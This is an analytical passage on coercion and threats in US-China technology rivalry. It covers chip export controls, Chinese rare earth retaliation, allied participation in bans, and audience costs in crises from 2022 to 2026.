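Dafoe and colleagues reviewed past crises and concluded that incidents are more provocative when they are deadly, disrespectful, public and apparently intentional, and when nobody apologises. A government can avoid some of these features by first making its demands privately and politely, but a threat that puts less of the government's reputation at risk may be less believable.

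Leaders can also choose not to retaliate after an incident. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft and killed its pilot. President Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and offered a deal, which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted. Apologies have calmed other incidents, including the collision near Hainan in 2001. Rules agreed in advance can help because forces that know how to respond to a dangerous manoeuvre are less likely to improvise.

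A leader who wants to back down still has to explain it at home. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston tested ways for Chinese leaders to back down in a 2015 survey experiment about an imaginary crisis with Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure by accepting United Nations mediation, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, or pointing out that a conflict would harm China's development. Threatening economic sanctions instead of force also helped, although that replaces one threat with another. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* recommends that governments discuss the role of Chinese public opinion with each other and account for it in their arrangements for managing crises.

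None of these measures removes the fear of a shift in power. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the options for addressing that fear into protecting AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. As in the debate over MAIM, retaliation works poorly against an unknown saboteur, and protection can look like a bid for dominance. Reassurance avoids both problems if the rival believes it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI by adopting common standards, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. A country could then expand its civilian AI with less risk of alarming others, if it did not cheat.

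### When silence leads to war

Avoiding threats can also be dangerous. In January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive line in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war to stop it. In July 1990, the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that Washington took no position on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. Iraq invaded eight days later, and an American-led coalition drove it out the following year. Historians disagree about how much either statement mattered, but in both cases the aggressor had reason to underestimate the American response.

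A government that does not say how it would respond to a rival's AI project could cause a similar mistake. If the developers do not know that the government would attack their project, they have less reason to offer inspections or choose a less alarming approach.

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasts two views of how conflicts begin. In one, two frightened states make each other more afraid, and the remedy is reassurance. In the other, an ambitious state keeps pushing because nobody stands up to it, and the remedy is firmness. Applying the wrong remedy makes war more likely, and a government often cannot tell which kind of rival it faces.

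Whether a rival is frightened or ambitious, a government can threaten it relatively safely by privately naming one specific act and promising to leave it alone if it refrains. A frightened rival learns how to avoid an attack, and an ambitious one learns what it would risk by going ahead. But the government has to be able to recognise the act and be willing to respond. If it did nothing, an ambitious rival would probably take its next warning less seriously.

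## Chip controls and rare earth retaliation, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. It did not ask China to refrain from anything or promise to lift the controls, so they were a way to deny China the technology rather than a threat. Over the next two years China responded by limiting its mineral exports. By 2025 each government was using its own controls to bargain over the other's.

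### Denial and the first retaliation

Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, describes a similar aim in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, which refers to restricting China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. This aim concerns what China can do rather than how it behaves.

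Under the first rule, exporters needed a licence for chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. BIS measured a chip's speed by multiplying its operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. It also reached the limit for data exchange, which was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800, which was equally fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, and sold it to China legally. It later made the H800 by slowing data exchange on its next chip, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

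A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was weaker still. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls again that December to more items, including the fast memory that AI chips need.

In July 2023, China announced its first mineral controls, which would require licences to export gallium and germanium. Both are used in specialised chips and military electronics, and China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium. Beijing said the licences were meant to protect national security and attached no demand to them. But Wei Jianguo, a former vice minister of commerce, made a threat that Beijing could disown. He called the controls "just a start" and said China would go further if the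 restrictions on its technology companies continued.

China went further when the United States extended its chip controls. Three days after the October 2023 extension, China announced that graphite exports would require licences. The day after Washington announced the December 2024 extension, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These replies came so quickly that the link was obvious without an official demand.

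The threat did not stop the Biden administration from issuing its AI Diffusion Rule six weeks after the ban, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the protests against it to industry and American partners, so Chinese retaliation probably had little to do with the decision. The minerals also gave China fairly little leverage. American manufacturers used small amounts and held some stocks, and a jump in antimony imports from Thailand and Mexico suggests that Chinese metal still reached them through third countries.

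### The tariff fight of 2025

Rare earths gave China much more leverage. President Trump announced large new tariffs on 2 April 2025, and two days later China required licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. China refined about 90% of the world's rare earths and made a similar share of the magnets, which are used in car motors, aircraft and hard drives. The United States imported less than $200 million worth of rare earth metals and compounds a year, so China could do a lot of damage while losing very little trade.

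By 11 April, American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. Officials met in Geneva in May, and each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. Rare earths were one reason, but markets had also fallen sharply, and tariffs that high were close to a trade embargo that hurt both countries.

The next round shows the effect of rare earths more clearly. China had agreed in Geneva to suspend its retaliatory measures, but it issued licences slowly. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets. Washington responded by stopping sales of chip-design software and aircraft engine parts to China. It said it would lift these restrictions once the magnets arrived, so both sides were using compellence. Magnet exports picked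 up over the summer. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July and then allowed the H20 sales it had blocked in April.

Each side regained something it had recently lost, so both threats worked at least in part. But China also learned that Washington would trade an export control for minerals, even though American officials had long described the chip controls as a non-negotiable security measure.

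### The October rules and the truce

On 30 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule. Its restrictions on blacklisted companies had generally not covered their separate subsidiaries. The new rule extended them to any firm at least half owned by blacklisted companies, which added thousands of Chinese firms. BIS was trying to prevent evasion and made no demand, but Beijing saw the rule as a new attack during a truce.

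China replied on 9 October by copying the American method of controlling goods made abroad. From December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Beijing would decide case by case on licences for uses in advanced chips and in AI with potential military applications. This was the first time the rare earth controls had mentioned AI. China also added five more rare earths to its list. The controls might have let Beijing delay chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American AI companies.

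The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff from 1 November, along with controls on all critical software. This was a clear threat, unlike the chip controls, because it had a deadline and a demand that China could meet by withdrawing its new rules. It would also be expensive to carry out, since both countries had found similar tariffs intolerable in April.

Neither side carried out its threat. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and China suspended its October rules for a year. In return, BIS (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, and Washington halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China also agreed to buy American soybeans and suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It kept the rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 but promised to grant licences more freely.

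Trump's threat probably helped to get the October rules suspended, but he also made concessions in return. Because both sides gave something up at the same time, nobody can tell how much China would have conceded to the threat alone. China got Washington to suspend a rule that was only a month old, but not to drop the older controls on chips and chipmaking machines, although Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 that December.

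A government that suspends a measure instead of repealing it can restore it quickly if the other side cheats, which makes the bargain easier to enforce. But the threat remains, so a company deciding where to buy magnets or chips for the next ten years has to assume that the supply may stop on the day the suspension ends.

### The summits in Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing on 14 May, and agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a Board of Trade to manage commerce. Washington still tightened existing controls during the truce. On 31 May BIS issued guidance that exporters also needed licences to sell advanced chips to the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes this as clarifying a requirement from 2023. Beijing could reasonably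 see it as a new restriction, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule had left the position unclear.

Xi visited Washington in September. According to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two summits produced, besides the AI dialogue and incident channel, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027. In November, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the return of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. The document does not mention the truce, but the two extensions are almost certainly connected, given the matching date.

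Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the formal terms, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep critical minerals flowing. American officials said that magnets were arriving too slowly, and Chinese officials could cite the May guidance as a grievance of their own. Because the bargain was unwritten, either side could easily break it without admitting it, by claiming that the bargain had never covered the step it took.

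### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, BIS released a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Such rentals had been legal. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia's top chips by the hour in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere. It also cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power.

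*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power over a network is not an export. BIS has now largely worked around that opinion by controlling the chips instead of the rental service. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere outside the United States will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the data centre's customers are companies from Macau or from other countries under an American arms embargo.

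"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure of speed used in the earlier rules. An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre would reach the limit with around 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which score about 36,000 each. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that leading laboratories use to train their models. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to split a large training run across several small rentals. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites, but that would be more useful for running finished models than for training new ones.

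The other main provisions are as follows:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the limit | A licence within 90 days, or they face future export restrictions |
| Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, whoever the customer is, unless an American-owned company is buying and the seller reports the sale |
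| Systems that recommend products or posts | No licence for the computing power they use |
| Chip factories abroad | Stricter checks before making advanced chips for designers from restricted countries |

Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to Stan. That leaves them some access to American computing power, but Washington can monitor that access and cut it off.

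The rule is a form of denial towards China, like the controls of 2022, because no change in Chinese behaviour would end it. It also includes a threat to other countries. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for governments that tolerate evasion, and may blacklist the companies involved. A government in South-East Asia can therefore meet the demand by not tolerating evasion, although BIS does not define how much evasion would count as toleration.

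Washington also kept room to bargain. BIS will review licence applications for data centres case by case rather than refuse them automatically. The 90 days end on 17 February 2027, so most operators will not feel the full effect until after the truce is due to end. The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS could soften the rule in the meantime without repealing it. But in an announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which suggests the change had support well beyond the export control agency.

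### China's reply and the Shenzhen meeting

China's foreign ministry and commerce ministry both replied on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). By the definition used in most research, the rule coerces South-East Asian governments more than it coerces China. But China lost something it had been counting on, so Guo's complaint has some substance.

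The commerce ministry was more precise. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes its spokesperson saying that China would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". The spokesperson coupled this threat with a call to return to consultation. However, the ministry did not name the countermeasures, set a deadline or say whether Washington had to withdraw the rule or only grant licences generously. That let Beijing wait without appearing to back down, but gave Washington little reason to act quickly.

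The two governments disagreed mainly about what the truce had allowed. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already could not buy the same chips. The Chinese ministries said it went against what the two presidents had agreed. In Baldwin's terms, Washington judged the rule against the purpose of the old controls, while Beijing judged it against the access Chinese companies had the week before.

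Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship announced in May, but gave no details or timetable. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that the ministry's account did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls. Trump said he and Xi had discussed AI, but AsiaOne lists no new commitment on it, and the dialogue and incident channel date from September. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised to buy, but its rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 tariff fight.

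Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, said China had learned to keep its promises in stages. Doing so protects China if Washington adds new restrictions, but a slow supply of magnets also gives American officials a reason to add them.

Washington imposed more restrictions after the meeting. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted seven firms in South-East Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group reports that the department delayed action against Megaspeed for months and acted only after press leaks exposed the delay.

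China could retaliate simply by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. But on 2 December Rhodium Group's analysts still described Chinese retaliation as something Washington worried about, which suggests that Beijing had not yet taken any major step. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where officials expected to extend the truce, so Beijing had good reason to save its countermeasures for that negotiation.

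### What each move obtained

The table classifies the main moves by what the government making them wanted and what it got.

| Move | Kind | Demand | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–24 | Denial | None | Mostly in force, with some chip sales allowed since |
| Chinese limits on gallium and other minerals, 2023–24 | Punishment and an unofficial threat | Stop adding controls | Washington added more |
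| Chinese rare earth licences, April 2025 | Compellence | Implied: withdraw the tariffs | Helped to lower tariffs and ease some technology restrictions |
| US stop on chip-design software, May 2025 | Compellence | Release the magnets | Exports partly recovered, and Washington lifted the stop |
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Denial | None | Traded away until January 2027 |
| Chinese rare earth rules, October 2025 | Threat | Implied: withdraw the Affiliates Rule | Traded away before most of them took effect |
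| US threat of a 100% tariff, October 2025 | Threat | Withdraw the October rules | Traded away |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | Denial of China, threat to other countries | Other countries must stop evasion | In force |
| Chinese threat of countermeasures, November 2026 | Threat | Do not persist with the rule | Washington has not changed the rule |

China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earth exports changed the other side's behaviour more than any other measure. They caused damage within weeks, did China little harm and were easy to loosen once Washington gave something in return. The gallium ban had the same form but did much less damage, which helps explain why it failed.

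Both governments mainly traded away their newest measures. The software restrictions lasted about six weeks and the Affiliates Rule about as long, whereas most of the 2022 machinery controls survived every round. Companies and officials had not yet adjusted to the new measures, and either government could drop one it had just imposed without giving up an established policy. Each side therefore has an incentive to impose something new before a summit to trade away. The November rule may serve that purpose too, although the officials who wrote it seem to have wanted it for its own sake, and Washington made no concessions on it in Shenzhen.

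None of these exchanges involved a demand that China build AI more slowly or more carefully. The two sides traded tariff relief for tariff relief, and access to minerals for access to software and chips. The exchanges therefore show that threatening to withhold some supplies can restore access to others, but they provide much less evidence about whether such threats could change how a rival develops advanced AI.

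### Chinese computing power and Chinese policy

The controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He had no obvious reason to overstate the effect of American policy. Chinese factories have also had to make AI chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, using slower methods that waste more of each wafer. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, even if Washington does not enforce the controls strictly.

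It is harder to say how much of that gap the controls caused. American companies would probably have spent more on data centres anyway, and Beijing has kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell. Smuggling and overseas rentals filled part of the gap, so the controls were looser in practice than on paper. The November rule should be a better test, because it closes one of those routes on a known date.

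The controls have not visibly reduced Chinese leaders' ambitions for AI. In August 2025 the Chinese government published a plan to have AI agents and devices in use across 70% of key sectors by 2027. Controls meant to deny China chips can work without changing its aims, but there is little evidence that scarcity has also persuaded Beijing to scale them back.

The controls did change how China pursued those aims. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up its first large state chip fund in 2014. Chinese AI companies were less keen to use Chinese chips, because American chips were better and came with software their engineers already knew. The controls gave these companies a reason to buy Chinese chips and help improve them. In 2024 Beijing started a third chip fund worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in late 2025 it told state-funded data centres to use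 only Chinese AI chips.

Critics of the controls, including Jensen Huang, argue that this drive for self-reliance is their main result. They are partly right, but Beijing's cool response to the H200 suggests that selling chips again would not stop it. After a supplier had cut them off, Chinese leaders had reason to prefer a worse chip they could count on. The controls probably brought self-reliance forward by several years, but they also made it harder to achieve by withholding the best machines.

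### Why the levers weaken

A threat to cut off supplies weakens as the target finds other suppliers. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $100 billion a year if it had no substitutes. If the country replaces 5% of its needs each year while trade continues normally, a cut-off after four years would still cost it $80 billion a year. If a first cut-off frightens its companies and government into replacing 15% a year instead, a second would cost $40 billion a year after four years and $25 billion a year after five.

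In the first embargo example, the rival gave up a project worth $30 billion because doing so made the embargo 80 percentage points less likely. If the embargo would cost the rival $40 billion, giving up the project would reduce its expected losses by $32 billion, so the threat would narrowly succeed. A year later, giving up the project would reduce them by only $20 billion, so the threat would fail even though the speaker was just as determined.

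When China held back rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for new production abroad, and its dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, an American mining company, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without such a guarantee, China could bankrupt a new competitor by flooding the market. China has also banned the export of its processing technology, which slows the development of alternative supplies. Chinese supplies of the heavier rare earths used in heat-resistant magnets remain especially hard to replace.

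American leverage weakens in the same way, but the chips China has to match keep improving. A magnet that works today will still work in 2030, so a new refinery outside China permanently reduces China's leverage. But a Chinese chip that matched the H200 in 2028 would be several generations behind Nvidia's best, and the United States can renew its leverage by withholding the latest chips for as long as they keep improving. China does not need to match those chips exactly, because it can use more chips and electricity or write more efficient software. At some point, a further restriction would no longer hold back the models China cares about most.

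Stockpiling helps the United States more than China. A few years' supply of rare earths takes up little space and costs little compared with the factories that depend on it. AI chips are expensive and soon out of date, so a large stock of them would lose much of its value before it was needed. However, a stockpile would only delay a shortage, and American manufacturers found in 2025 that theirs would not last long.

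For now, both governments gain from delay. American companies need several more years to build magnet factories, and Chinese companies need at least as long to make competitive chips in large numbers. This helps explain why Washington and Beijing keep extending a truce that neither fully observes. It also suggests that the truce would be in most danger when one side no longer needs the other's supplies but can still withhold its own from the other.

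## What threats cost with allies and at home

The United States can keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China only if Dutch and Japanese companies stop selling them too. It can keep up a tariff or an export ban only as long as American farmers, manufacturers and chip companies put up with their losses. These groups bear much of the cost of a threat they did not choose to make, and they can get round the rules, lobby against them or vote for somebody else.

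### Why allies hesitate

An allied government that joins an export ban gives up its companies' sales to the rival, and the rival may retaliate. Suppose the lost sales would cost the ally $3 billion, and it sees a 20% chance of retaliation costing another $10 billion. Joining then costs it $5 billion on average. Washington threatens $8 billion in penalties if the ally refuses, but the ally sees only a 50% chance that it will impose them, so refusing costs $4 billion on average. The ally will join only if it thinks the ban is worth at least $1 billion to its own security.

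A rival such as China can weaken the coalition by threatening its most exposed member, without acting against the United States. If China convinced that ally that retaliation was 50% likely, joining would cost $8 billion, and the ban would have to be worth at least $4 billion to the ally.

Allies also have a reason to delay joining a ban that American companies already obey, because in the meantime their own companies can take over the customers the Americans gave up.

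### Chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan

American pressure on the Netherlands worked best at stopping exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2019, after repeated American requests, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China expire, and it has blocked such exports since. This cost ASML little at first, because China's leading chipmaker had reportedly ordered only one.

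Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light, were harder to restrict. ASML had sold many of them to China, and Chinese factories can print fairly advanced circuits with them by exposing each layer several times. When Washington restricted American toolmakers' sales to China in October 2022, Lam Research, one of those toolmakers, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of sales the following year, while Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in January 2023 that her country would not sign up just because Washington had been pressing it for two years. The three governments reached an understanding later that month, but Japan's controls on 23 kinds of equipment began only in July, and the Dutch ones in September.

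Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China in its export controls, which gave Beijing less of an excuse to retaliate. Even so, three days after the Dutch published their controls, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. Both countries were among the largest buyers of Chinese gallium. When Washington asked for tighter limits in 2024, Chinese officials reportedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation, and Toyota told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to minerals.

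Chinese companies used the delay and the gaps to stock up on equipment. ASML's sales to China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 (14% of its total) to €10.2 billion in 2024 (36%). Most of the machines it sold there were older ones that the rules still allowed. In 2025 the House Select Committee on China calculated that the five leading toolmakers, three of them American, had sold China $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The committee complained that differences between the three countries' rules let foreign companies make sales that American ones could not.

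Washington could also threaten to restrict allies' exports itself, because American law lets BIS claim authority over foreign machines that contain American technology. BIS used this power against many countries in December 2024 but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. Three months earlier, the Dutch government had replaced American licensing of two older ASML models with its own. Allies seem to prefer writing their own restrictions to following American ones. This suits Washington too, since a Dutch rule stays in force when an American president changes policy.

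### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that go into almost every car. Wingtech had been on an American blacklist since December 2024. According to court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from the coming Affiliates Rule.

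On 30 September, the day BIS published that rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block Nexperia's decisions. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive a week later. Karremans said he acted because the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied that Washington had prompted him. The timing makes it hard to believe that American policy played no part, but the Dutch also had their own worries.

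China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, cut production in the United States and Canada, and estimated that it would make 110,000 fewer cars and lose 150 billion yen (about $1 billion). That expected loss is about half of Nexperia's annual revenue of roughly $2 billion.

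Trump and Xi settled most of the matter in Busan. China agreed to allow exports of the chips, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. This ended the worst of the shortage but not the dispute inside Nexperia. The Dutch head office had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation and kept the chief executive suspended.

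The episode gave other allies two reasons to be careful. China had retaliated against a Dutch company and its customers, most of whom had nothing to do with American export controls. Washington had then traded away the rule that helped start the trouble, in a meeting the Dutch did not attend. The ban also hurt China, since it gave European carmakers a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

### South-East Asia and Brazil

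The November 2026 rule put similar pressure on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which have less reason than Japan to fear Chinese AI. The Commerce Department singled them out as having a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion to China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

The South-East Asian governments responded politely. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a Singaporean statement that the country does not condone companies using its name to get round other countries' laws. Two Singaporean ministries said they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country did not want to become "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies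 how it would affect them. Three days before the rule came out, Malaysia had begun checking whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into the country.

Some of this cooperation predates the rule. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 in a case involving $390 million worth of servers, and Malaysia has required permits for re-exports of American AI chips since July 2025. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with no chips in them. But these measures did not prevent the case that embarrassed Washington, in which Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang. The company denies wrongdoing.

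These governments would lose a lot by enforcing the rule strictly. Data centres bring them investment, and Chinese companies are some of the best customers. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) expected the rule to damage both the region's reputation and its plans for AI. Some companies may wait. The regional head of Digital Realty, an American data centre operator, said it was "still an interim rule".

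Brazil's interests are probably the hardest to reconcile with the rule. TikTok announced in December 2025 that it would spend over 200 billion reais (about $38 billion) on a data centre in the state of Ceará, and its parent, ByteDance, is one of the Chinese companies most eager for American chips. The American exemption for systems that recommend posts may cover much of TikTok's computing there, but the chips would still generally need a licence to enter Brazil. China is also Brazil's largest trading partner, so a Brazilian government has little to gain from policing Chinese customers for the United States.

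### When cooperation lasts

In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to delay a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe by forbidding European companies to supply equipment made under American licence. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany wanted the gas and told their companies to honour their contracts. The United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which weakened its case. Washington dropped the ban in November.

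Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of economic sanctions, helps explain the failure. Martin found that other governments are more likely to join sanctions when the leading country accepts substantial costs and works through an international institution. Under the 2022 controls on chipmaking machines, American toolmakers gave up sales nine months before their Japanese competitors did, and the allies eventually followed. Washington has since weakened its example by letting Nvidia sell chips in China, and a Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should forgo customers there.

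Export bans are also easier to enforce when fewer companies are involved. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which are about the size of a bus and need its engineers to keep them running, so the Dutch government can enforce its ban by watching one company. AI chips pass through many resellers, and customers can rent them without moving anything across a border. South-East Asian governments may therefore fail to stop diversion even if they sincerely want to.

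Shared fear of China seems to influence allies more than threats or inducements do. Japan and the Netherlands have their own reasons to worry about Chinese military power or technology theft, so their export controls would probably outlast American pressure. Governments that adopt controls only to avoid a penalty have no reason to look hard for violations.

### Audience costs

Leaders who threaten a rival in public also risk losing support at home. Fearon argued in 1994 that voters punish leaders who make a foreign threat and then back down, and called this political penalty "audience costs". Suppose a leader would lose 10 units of support by imposing an embargo, because it raises prices, and 4 by letting the rival go ahead. The leader would rather give way. But if the leader had publicly threatened the embargo and would lose another 8 units by backing down, giving way would mean losing 12,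 so the leader would impose the embargo. A rival that understands this has good reason to believe the threat.

If the rival's leader has also made a public promise, both leaders would find it too politically damaging to back down, and could end up in a conflict that neither would have chosen at the start. Fearon expected democracies to gain most from audience costs, since their voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

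In a survey experiment on 1,127 American adults, published in 2007, Michael Tomz tested whether the public penalises a president for making an empty threat. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that the president promised to push the invaders back with American troops and then did nothing. The invaders succeeded in both versions, but 49% of participants disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, against 33% for the president who had stayed out. The penalty was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating, and larger among politically active people. Many of those who disapproved worried about the country's reputation.

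Later experiments make the penalty for backing down look less automatic. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that participants were much less critical of a president who said that new information justified the retreat. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016) found that some people dislike threats themselves, so a leader can lose support just by making one.

Real crises show much less sign of audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves to act. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or exactly what would trigger them. If they back down, they can say that the rival's action was not the kind they had meant, or that the rival conceded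 enough elsewhere.

Voters also cared more about the policy than about a leader's consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that wanted to avoid a conflict punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Hawkish voters do punish weakness, but they would do so even if the leader had made no threat. Authoritarian governments that receive a threat often don't see it as the theory assumes, so an American president's fear of voters may not make it more credible to them.

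Leaders who would be punished heavily for bluffing may avoid it, in which case audience costs would affect their decisions without being observed. Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid reckless bluffs mainly because such bluffs are bad policy. Their explanation is more convincing for most crises, but their findings are compatible with Tomz's because he described an unusually clear promise followed by an unexplained retreat, and experienced politicians try to avoid both.

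A leader can drop even a clear threat if he gets something in return, as Trump did in October 2025 when he dropped his threat of a 100% tariff. A threat to sabotage a superintelligence project would be even easier to abandon, because a president could say that the rival's laboratory had not yet fully automated its research, and few voters could judge whether that was true. Audience costs would therefore do little to make such a threat believable, unless the president had named something voters could see, such as a particular data centre.

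### Chinese audiences

Chinese leaders do not face elections, so Fearon's argument suggests that their public threats should be less believable than American ones. Jessica Weeks replied in 2008 that senior officials can punish leaders in many authoritarian states, and that threats by such states are about as successful as those by democracies. Her point probably applies less to China now than it did then. Xi has abolished the limit on his terms as president and removed many senior generals, so few people could punish him for a bluff.

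Ordinary Chinese people seem to dislike empty threats. In survey experiments by Xiaojun Li and Dingding Chen (2021), participants approved less of their government when it failed to follow through on a threat. But Quek and Johnston found that the way a leader backs down can reduce the disapproval. Because China censors criticism of the government, some participants in these experiments may have hidden their disapproval. Real leaders can also keep a retreat out of the news, which the experiments did not allow.

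The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues that the Chinese government can use public anger to make its position more credible. Breaking up a patriotic protest could turn the crowd against the government, so allowing one suggests to foreign governments that it is willing to stand firm. In 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government let crowds besiege the American embassy in Beijing. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, it kept protesters off the streets, which suggested that it wanted a deal. But allowing a protest may also make it harder for the government to compromise later.

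Disputes over chips have left Beijing more room to back down than these crises did. The commerce ministry's vague threat of countermeasures in November 2026 did not commit China to any particular response. Losing access to rented computers also angers fewer people than the death of a pilot does. Chinese leaders can probably back down in a technology dispute if they want to. Their own view of the stakes is more likely to stop them than public opinion is.

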